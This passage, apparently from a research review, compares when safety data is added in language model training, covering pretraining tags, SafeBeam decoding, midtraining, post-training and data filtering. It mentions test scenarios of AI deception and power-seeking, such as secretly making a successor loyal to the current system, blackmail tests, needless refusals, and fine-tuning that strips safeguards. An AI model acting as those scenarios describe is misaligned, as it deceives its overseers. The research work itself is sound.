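The score is the log probability of the extended answer, and the risk is the probability that the tag would come next. SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates with the highest risk, then keeps those with the highest scores among the rest. Because it always discards half and applies no fixed standard of safety, it still selects a harmful continuation when every candidate is harmful.

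In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues insert short written reflections into the training text to teach the model to judge whether the preceding text is safe. They argue that safe data alone isn't enough, because a model can combine harmless knowledge into harmful behaviour.

### Interventions from the first token

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and applied their interventions from the beginning. Their main measure, here called the harmful-completion rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before any instruction tuning, the rate was 44% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text and 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

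All models then went through instruction tuning that included refusals, after which they had similarly low rates. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After this benign fine-tuning, the rate was 38.8% for the standard model and 8.4% for the model with all the interventions. The next table shows how this rate changed as they added the interventions one at a time.

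| Pretraining data | Harmful-completion rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering out all the harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They also credit moral education with the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. Moral education might have lowered it more if it had not come after the other two.

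The tags worked much better when added during pretraining. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction tuning, the rate after benign fine-tuning was about 30%, although those models had also seen far fewer tagged texts.

The safety-pretrained model scored about as well as the standard one on general benchmarks. It was also no more likely to refuse when tested on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although elsewhere in the paper Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in needless refusals.

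### Starting after 0, 20 or 60% of training

Sam and colleagues kept the model size at 1.7 billion parameters and used the same intervention data. One run included the interventions from the start. Two others used only safe text at first and added the interventions after 120 billion or 360 billion tokens (20% or 60% of the run). The fourth used only safe text throughout. A delayed start might let a model learn language and general facts from safe text before it sees difficult subjects.

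Every model then went through the same SFT on instructions, which included some refusals, and finally one pass through GSM8K. Both phases used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Sam and colleagues measured the harmful-completion rate after each of the three stages. They tested whether base models would continue the opening of a harmful text, and tested the later stages on four standard collections of harmful requests. Ordinary decoding here means top-k sampling from the ten most probable tokens.

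Sam and colleagues plot the rates but don't list them. The table shows the highest value marked on each plot's axis in the January 2026 version, and the start times that gave the lowest rates.

| Stage | Axis marked up to | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 20–60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 6% | 20–60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 60% | About 20% | 0% |

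With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, which is consistent with Maini and colleagues' results. After instruction tuning, all the rates were low and differed little between start times. The differences were clearest after benign fine-tuning, as they were for early music data in Feng and colleagues' models.

Which starting point works best with ordinary decoding after benign fine-tuning is less certain than the table suggests. Sam and colleagues name a start at about 20% of pretraining in their discussion of the results, but 0% or 20% in the plot's caption. Both descriptions suggest that the model with the 60% start lost more of its safety in fine-tuning than the model with the 20% start.

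The plots include error bands for ordinary decoding, based on five rounds of sampling. These bands don't show how much two pretraining runs with the same start time would differ, so small differences between start times could be due to chance in pretraining. Repeating the runs would have been expensive, since each used 32 H100 processors for about a week.

SafeBeam depends on an early start because it works only as well as the model predicts the tag, and a model that has seen tags since the beginning has had more training in predicting them. A base model trained without the tag gives SafeBeam no useful information.

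### Capabilities, needless refusals and internal representations

The February 2026 version also reports average scores on general benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, factual recall and mathematics. The model with interventions from the start averaged 37.2%, the models with interventions starting at 20% and 60% averaged 36.7% and 35.6%, and the model without interventions averaged 36.1%. Early safety data therefore did no visible harm to general ability. The scores don't show a steady benefit from starting earlier either, since all four are within 1.6 points of each other and the model without interventions outscored the one that received them from 60%.

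To check for needless refusals, Sam and colleagues gave the models about 300 harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset. Another language model judged whether each response was helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. With ordinary decoding, models given safety data earlier in pretraining complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they did give were more helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that if a model has seen the tag more often in training, the candidates that remain after SafeBeam discards the riskiest half are better.

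They also looked for differences inside the models. They fed each model safe and unsafe web texts and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two using the final layer's internal state at the last token. The probe's training set had 500 examples of each. They measured the probe's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe text as more harmful than a randomly chosen safe one.

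Starting the interventions earlier improved the probe's performance only slightly when the pretraining data had no tags. The effect was larger with tags, and the model with interventions from the start had the highest AUC. The first and middle layers showed a similar pattern but separated the texts less well than the final layer.

Sam and colleagues take this as evidence that early interventions reshape a model's internal representations. However, the safety ratings that define the probe's two groups come from the rating scheme Maini and colleagues used to decide which texts to tag. Training on tagged text therefore trains a model to make nearly the same classification, and starting earlier gives it more examples. The probe results may mostly measure how well each model learned to predict the tag.

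Better separation didn't always lead to safer behaviour. The model with interventions from the start of pretraining separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly, but with ordinary decoding it usually complied with more harmful requests than the models whose interventions started at 20% or 60%. A model can represent the difference between safe and harmful text without using it to choose its answers. SafeBeam makes the choice depend on this difference, which is consistent with the earliest start having an advantage under that method.

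### An earlier start also means more safety data

Sam and colleagues write in the January abstract that they kept the underlying data fixed and varied only the timing. But the interventions continued to the end of each run once they began, so models that started them earlier were also trained on more intervention data. The design resembles Liu and colleagues' simplest timing test, which introduced code later at the same mixture weight.

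All three models with interventions had them during the last 40% of training. The model that started at 0% therefore received safety data both early and late, with the additional early data replacing purely safe text during the first 60%. For base and instruction-tuned models with ordinary decoding, this additional data brought no benefit over the later starts. On these measures, starting late left no deficit to compensate for by giving the data more weight.

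The results with SafeBeam, and perhaps those for the 60% start after benign fine-tuning, leave a gap that a developer might want to close. But none of the runs gave the interventions more weight to make up for a late start, so the experiment doesn't test whether that would work.

The next table shows the weight the interventions would have needed, as a multiple of their weight in the run that had them from the start. The last two columns give the weights that would match learning-rate-weighted exposure. One assumes that the learning rate stays at its peak until the last tenth of training, then falls to zero, and the other assumes that it falls linearly throughout.

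| Start | Tokens remaining (billions) | Weight to match tokens | Weight to match exposure, late decay | Weight to match exposure, linear decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 480 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| 60% | 240 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.25 |

Suppose 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages were spread evenly over the whole run, at a weight of 17%. Fitting them into the last 240 billion tokens would take a weight of 42%, which is high but possible. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero and each token's exposure is scaled by the learning rate, matching the total exposure would take a weight of 104%, which is impossible. A test at 42% would show whether a model can absorb that much safety data late in training without losing general ability or refusing too often.

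The late-start models in this experiment had seen only safe text before the interventions began, so they had to learn about harmful subjects for the first time but had no harmful behavior to unlearn. A developer who discovers a safety problem late has usually trained the model on ordinary web text, including harmful pages. Achille and colleagues found a related difference in image networks, where misleading early images did more lasting damage than pure noise. A late start after unfiltered text might therefore be harder to repair than these results suggest.

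Comparing late interventions with a baseline trained only on safe text may also make them look more effective than they usually would, because that baseline is less safe than a model trained on ordinary web text, at least after benign fine-tuning. A run with ordinary web text for the first 60% of pretraining and interventions afterwards would be closer to the developer's situation.

### What the non-monotonic pattern rules out

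Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't equalise the amount of safety data across models. In the February version, they reply that more intervention tokens didn't always produce a safer model. If the amount were the only cause and more were always better, the model with interventions from the start, which saw the most safety data, would have done best in every test, but with ordinary decoding it usually didn't.

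This is a good argument against the claim that more safety data is always better. But it doesn't separate timing from amount, because each start time was tested with only one amount. A start at 20% might work well because the model first learns from safe text, or because 480 billion tokens of mixed training contain a better amount of safety data than 600 billion do. For example, too much synthetic text could leave too little ordinary writing.

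The reply is even weaker for SafeBeam. At all three stages, the run with the most tagged text had the lowest rate, as expected if only the amount of training with the tag mattered. The exception was a test with adversarially optimised prompts, where introducing safety data at 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the most robust models under SafeBeam, while timing made no clear difference under ordinary decoding.

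A run with interventions only in the first 40% of training could be compared directly with the run that starts them at 60%, because both would contain the same number of intervention tokens at the same weight. It would also test whether the model keeps its safety behaviour through the next 360 billion tokens of other text. A second new run, with interventions starting at 60% and given 2.5 times the weight, could be compared with the run that had them throughout to test whether extra weight compensates for a late start.

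### Two versions of the conclusion

In discussing related work, Feng and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues as showing that safety interventions have a greater effect the earlier they begin. Sam and colleagues did write in their January abstract that an earlier start generally gives more robust models, but the abstract of the February version no longer supports such a general claim. The page *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining* on Manifund, a research funding platform, cites the study more cautiously, as evidence that the effects are sensitive to timing.

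The two versions differ more in emphasis than in their main safety results. In the January results section, Sam and colleagues already recommended starting safety data at 20% or 60% of pretraining for ordinary decoding and at 0% for SafeBeam, but they left this distinction out of the abstract. In the conclusion, they stressed that starting at 0% or 20% was beneficial when the model later underwent benign fine-tuning.

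The way they describe the start times also makes the broader claim look stronger. Their plots place the run without interventions at 100%, as if it were the latest start, so any benefit from having interventions at all looks like a benefit from introducing them earlier. One passage of the January introduction also uses "early" for starts at both 20% and 60%. A 20% start is early compared with 60% or never, but late compared with 0%, and with ordinary decoding it often did better than the 0% start.

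Feng and colleagues' citation of Sam and colleagues is therefore understandable, but it adds little to their own evidence that early exposure improves retention. Their one-pass test with music controlled for the amount of data, which Sam and colleagues did not do for safety data. For a developer who will use ordinary decoding, the safety results give no clear reason to introduce safety data from the first token rather than 20% of the way through pretraining.

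## Safety data in post-training compared with pretraining

Sam and colleagues introduced safety data no later than 60% of the way through pretraining. Many developers start much later, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests only in SFT and preference training. Maini and colleagues' standard model, which also learned to refuse only in post-training, looked about as safe as their safety-pretrained model until the models were fine-tuned on benign data. Comparing pretraining with post-training therefore requires testing the models again after further training.

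### Preference labels throughout training or only at the end

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early comparison using 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid three kinds of output: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

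Of the five methods they tried, conditional training gave the best overall balance between avoiding such output and preserving general ability. It places a marker c_i before each segment x_i according to the segment's score R(x_i):

c_i = "good" if R(x_i) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

where t is a chosen threshold. The model learns to predict the markers together with the text. It still learns from bad text, but it learns to expect that text after a "bad" marker, and starting the output with a "good" marker steers it away. Maini and colleagues' warning tag works on a similar principle. For offensive language, the score was the probability of toxicity according to a classifier. Its average over generated texts fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training.

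Korbak and colleagues tested a late start by training models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and introducing the markers for the rest. They reset the learning-rate schedule for the late phase and searched for its best learning rate and batch size. The total number of tokens stayed the same.

Models trained with markers only late in training did not match the model trained with them from the start on any of the three tasks. On the personal information task, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in the last half, and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The difference was larger when an automated search looked for prompts that would make the models leak personal information. The search needed ten rounds to make the model with early markers leak as much as a model with late markers did after one.

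Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. Their test can't separate the amount of feedback from its timing, because the models that received feedback late had only half or a tenth as many labelled tokens. A higher weight could not have made up the difference, since every segment in the late phase already had a marker, so a developer would have to lengthen the run instead.

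Unlike Sam and colleagues' late-start models, the late models here had also learned, in the first part of training, to produce offensive text and personal information with no marker to set it apart, and they had to unlearn this.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studied a less direct kind of safety data. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model trained on it might learn to predict such behaviour from AI systems, including itself. Tice and colleagues therefore generated documents, including news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act in an aligned way, as their developers and users intend.

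Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One model trained on the aligned documents throughout both phases, and another only in midtraining. A third finished midtraining without them and then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half from the aligned documents and half replayed from midtraining.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT followed by preference training. Both stages included safety examples. Tice and colleagues tested the models before and after post-training on questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the current system's values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer.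 In the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Aligned documents | Tokens (billions) | Weight | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the added description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
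| Final extra phase | 0.5 | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The model trained without aligned documents still chose the misaligned answer about a third of the time after post-training. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show how well post-training would have worked with examples about those behaviours.

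Before post-training, the later the documents came, the better the model scored. Post-training changed the models' ranking. The misalignment rate rose by 4 percentage points in the model with documents throughout, by 18 points in the one with documents only in midtraining, and by 14 points in the one with the final phase. As in Feng and colleagues' experiments with music, a late start looked better right after the late data than it did after further training. But the model with documents throughout had also seen eleven times as many document tokens.

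Even with this disadvantage, the final phase's result was only 2 points worse without the added description and practically equal with it. Extra tokens and a rewarmed learning rate, which started at three quarters of the pretraining peak and fell to zero, compensated for the late timing. By the published schedules, documents spread throughout training had a learning-rate-weighted exposure of about 2.8 billion tokens, compared with 0.19 billion for the final phase.

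Midtraining and the final phase began at the same learning rate and both reduced it to zero, so the documents had the same exposure of 0.19 billion tokens in each. But the final phase, which gave the documents a weight of 50% instead of 1% and placed them last, led to a clearly lower misalignment rate after post-training. Here, a high weight at the end did no visible harm to the behaviour it was meant to teach, unlike the late 80% code mix in Liu and colleagues' runs.

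These comparisons call for caution because each condition had only one training run, and the reported errors cover differences in question wording and order, not differences between runs. The documents also matched the test closely, with about 2,800 for each question. On a separate set of questions with no matching documents, the rates after post-training were 9.6% for documents throughout, 21.6% for midtraining only and 12.6% for the final phase. The pattern therefore extended beyond the questions used to write the documents, though both sets had the same form.

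The small advantage of an early start also depended on the prompt. Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment with models whose other training data contained little discussion of AI. After post-training, models given the documents only in the final phase did better than models given them throughout (11.9% against 15.6%). When the prompt included the added description, the models given documents throughout did better (7.3% against 12.4%).

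A model that saw documents about misaligned AI systems throughout training had a misalignment rate of 50.8% before post-training and 26.9% after it. Surprisingly, its rate after post-training was lower than that of a model that had seen no added documents. When the documents appeared only in the final phase, the rates were 73.5% and 45.7%. The first model should have remained more misaligned if early data always had the most lasting effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. They have no clear explanation for why the first model became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still seeing these documents.

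They also tested retention by fine-tuning the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates generally stayed near their values at the end of post-training, whatever the pretraining data had been, so there was no large loss of alignment that early documents could have prevented. They also fine-tuned the models on harmful advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, which can make a model misaligned more broadly. Including aligned documents throughout pretraining did not consistently protect against this.

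Adding the documents modestly lowered capability scores. After post-training, the average across seven benchmarks was 49% without the documents, 45% with them throughout, and 47% with either method of adding them late.

### Results from larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents in a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one version trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. The documents had a weight of 100% in this phase. All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

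On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions of the model ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. On more realistic conversations, the version trained with aligned documents and the version trained with misaligned ones usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version trained with neither. On tasks in which the model used tools, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made alignment a more prominent subject.

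This result weakens the case for alignment documents of this kind, but it gives little information about timing because OpenAI did not insert the documents earlier in pretraining. OpenAI lists earlier insertion and more data as possible improvements. After reasoning training, the documents still had an effect on questions that resembled them, but their content made little consistent difference on more distant tests. A late phase therefore shouldn't be judged only on questions that resemble its data.

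Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports more success with different documents, some discussing the constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave and others telling stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Anthropic found that these documents improved alignment and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. A small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas also reduced harmful actions to zero in a test of AI agents. By contrast, training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail without improving a separate alignment assessment. Late examples can thus work well when they teach a principle that carries over to other situations.

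Data placed before post-training can also change what a model learns from post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of desired behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents discussed. In a related experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* found that the later fine-tuning on conversations effectively instilled the desired traits, even in situations unlike those in training.

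Training on documents before post-training doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what it learns well. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used 3,000 documents to teach a model compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their 26-question test, compared with 40% for instruction tuning, but later instruction tuning on unrelated subjects weakened the effect.

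### The share of safety examples in fine-tuning

A developer who leaves safety data until post-training can still choose what share of the examples concerns safety. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied this share and tested whether changing it could replace an earlier phase. They used open Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues built their midtraining data from 185,000 harmful and ordinary prompts, producing about 200 million tokens. For each prompt, the base model wrote a document setting out the goal, relevant knowledge and possible consequences, then a reasoned answer. Another model checked the results. Zhao and colleagues also midtrained other copies of the base models on data from Maini and colleagues or from Tice and colleagues. These datasets were much larger, at about 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion tokens respectively.

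Each model then went through SFT on about 10,000 examples. The table gives the harmful-completion rate of the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data before SFT | No safety examples in SFT | Half safety examples | Only safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Data from Maini and colleagues | 17.3% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Data from Tice and colleagues | 14.5% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
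| Safety midtraining | 7.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The first row shows the effect of giving late safety data more weight. Raising the share of safety examples from half to all lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests by less than one point, and the model still complied more often than the safety-midtrained model did after SFT without any safety examples. However, the midtrained model had trained on far more safety data in total, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 10,000 examples came too late or were too few.

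The source of the SFT examples could matter more than their share. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning in the examples, the 4-billion-parameter base model had a rate of 26.8% after SFT on only safety examples. With the same method, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 8.0%, better than the 11.2% of its safety-midtrained counterpart after SFT with no safety examples. Late training can therefore sometimes match earlier training, at least right after the late training ends.

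The middle rows show that the effect of safety data added before SFT can be fragile. Without safety examples in SFT, the models trained earlier on data from Maini and colleagues or Tice and colleagues were slightly less safe than the model with no earlier safety data, although their SFT examples came from a different model. The safety-midtrained model retained its safe behaviour much better, possibly because its SFT examples for ordinary tasks used the same pattern of reasoning as its midtraining data, including attention to consequences. General fine-tuning may therefore have partly repeated the safety training.

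Zhao and colleagues also compared the same reasoning data in midtraining and in SFT. The 4-billion-parameter model had a harmful-completion rate of 7.5% when the data were used in midtraining and 22.8% when they were used directly as SFT. Both phases began from the same finished base model, so the data arrived equally late, and the difference must come from how the model trained on them. For example, midtraining taught the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers. The result is therefore not strong evidence for teaching safety earlier. The 22.8% is also oddly high, given that SFT on about 10,000 examples, half of them about safety, had reached 10.8%.

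The result for retention was clearer with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter models on either a mix of safety and general tasks or general tasks alone. Leaving out the safety tasks lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary base model, but by only 1.4 points for the safety-midtrained model.

### Needless refusals and repeated safety data

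Unlike giving more weight to code, giving more weight to safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the size of the midtraining phase fixed and varied the share of harmful prompts. With only harmful prompts, harmful completions fell to zero, but needless refusals rose sharply and the model became less useful. A share of 25% gave the best balance. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning made models reject harmless questions. A developer may therefore have to stop raising the weight of late safety data even if the model can still learn from more of it.

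Supervised fine-tuning on a mix of safety data and harmless data can teach safe behaviour that later fine-tuning removes. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) first trained a model on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, mixed with 9,000 harmless instructions, and then on between 1,000 and 10,000 further harmless instructions. Small amounts of the later data did little damage, but larger amounts made the model's answers increasingly harmful until the damage levelled off.

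Repeating safety examples during later fine-tuning can limit this loss, much as replay does for other data. In the method described in *GR-SAP* (2026), synthetic safety examples generated by the model itself make up 10% of the new fine-tuning data. Tests with different shares indicated that 10% was enough to retain safety. The method includes more difficult cases than random sampling would, because these are rare but mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. *DataRx* (2026) found that randomly chosen safety examples gave inconsistent protection, so the choice of examples matters as well as their share.

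This repair works only if whoever fine-tunes the model includes the safety examples. A developer who offers fine-tuning as a service can add them automatically, but the developer of an open model can't control what users train it on. A final stage of safety training before release has a similar limit, because the safety data no longer come last once a user trains the model further.

These experiments are more informative about the share of safety data than about its order. Zhao and colleagues changed the proportions within one SFT phase, and *GR-SAP* concerns safety data added to a later phase. To isolate order, a developer would have to train three models on the same safety and capability examples, one with the safety examples first, one with the capability examples first, and one with the two mixed, then fine-tune all three on harmless data.

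### When later training supplies what pretraining left out

Developers can also make a model safer by leaving hazardous knowledge out of its pretraining data. They then hope that late data will not compensate, since a user could try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out text related to dangerous uses of biology and replaced it with other text. They measured the result with questions on related but harmless facts.

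The filters removed roughly 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted relearning it when trained for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text from the field. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. This is probably because circuit breaking suppresses knowledge the model already has, while a filtered model has little to recover.

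Filtering does not prevent a model from using hazardous information that someone includes in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this, so the two methods complemented each other, but no defence withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false documents on the subject late in training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the test questions.

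Comparing these results with those of Tice and colleagues suggests that the effect of late data depends on what the model is learning. The two groups used the same architecture and nearly the same pretraining data. Half a billion tokens of late documents almost eliminated misaligned choices before post-training, while 300 million tokens of late text did not readily restore knowledge of a field. Choosing the aligned action in a described situation may require only a general tendency, whereas knowing a field requires many separate facts. The training settings also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

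The filtering experiment doesn't show that the model could never learn the missing knowledge, because the late phase used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training, and far fewer than the filter had removed. A limited amount of late training failed to replace a much larger amount of early data, as in Akter and colleagues' test of reasoning data.

The next table compares the main experiments.

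| Experiment | Stages compared | Data | Immediate result | Retention | Higher late weight tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Labels throughout, in the last half or in the last tenth | 3.32, 1.66 or about 0.33 billion tokens | Best with labels throughout | Not tested | No, all late text already had labels |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents throughout, in midtraining or in a final phase | 5.5, 0.5 or 0.5 billion tokens | Best with the final phase | Throughout and final phase similar after post-training, midtraining only worse | Yes, 50% instead of 1% |
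| OpenAI | Documents before reasoning training, or none | 0.34 billion tokens | – | Small gain on similar questions, no clear benefit from aligned content on realistic tests | Weight of 100%, with no early comparison |
| Zhao and colleagues | Midtraining or SFT | 0.2 billion tokens or about 10,000 examples | Usually better with midtraining | Midtrained models kept most of their safety after general SFT and reinforcement learning | Yes, up to 100% of SFT |
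| *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* | Safety examples mixed into SFT | 1,000 of 10,000 examples | – | Worse with more harmless fine-tuning, then level | No, share fixed at 10% |
| *GR-SAP* | Safety examples repeated in later fine-tuning | 10% of examples | – | Safety retained | Several shares, with 10% enough |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous subject filtered from pretraining, then supplied late | About 0.3 billion late tokens | Little knowledge of the subject | Substantial resistance to relearning | Late text entirely on the subject |
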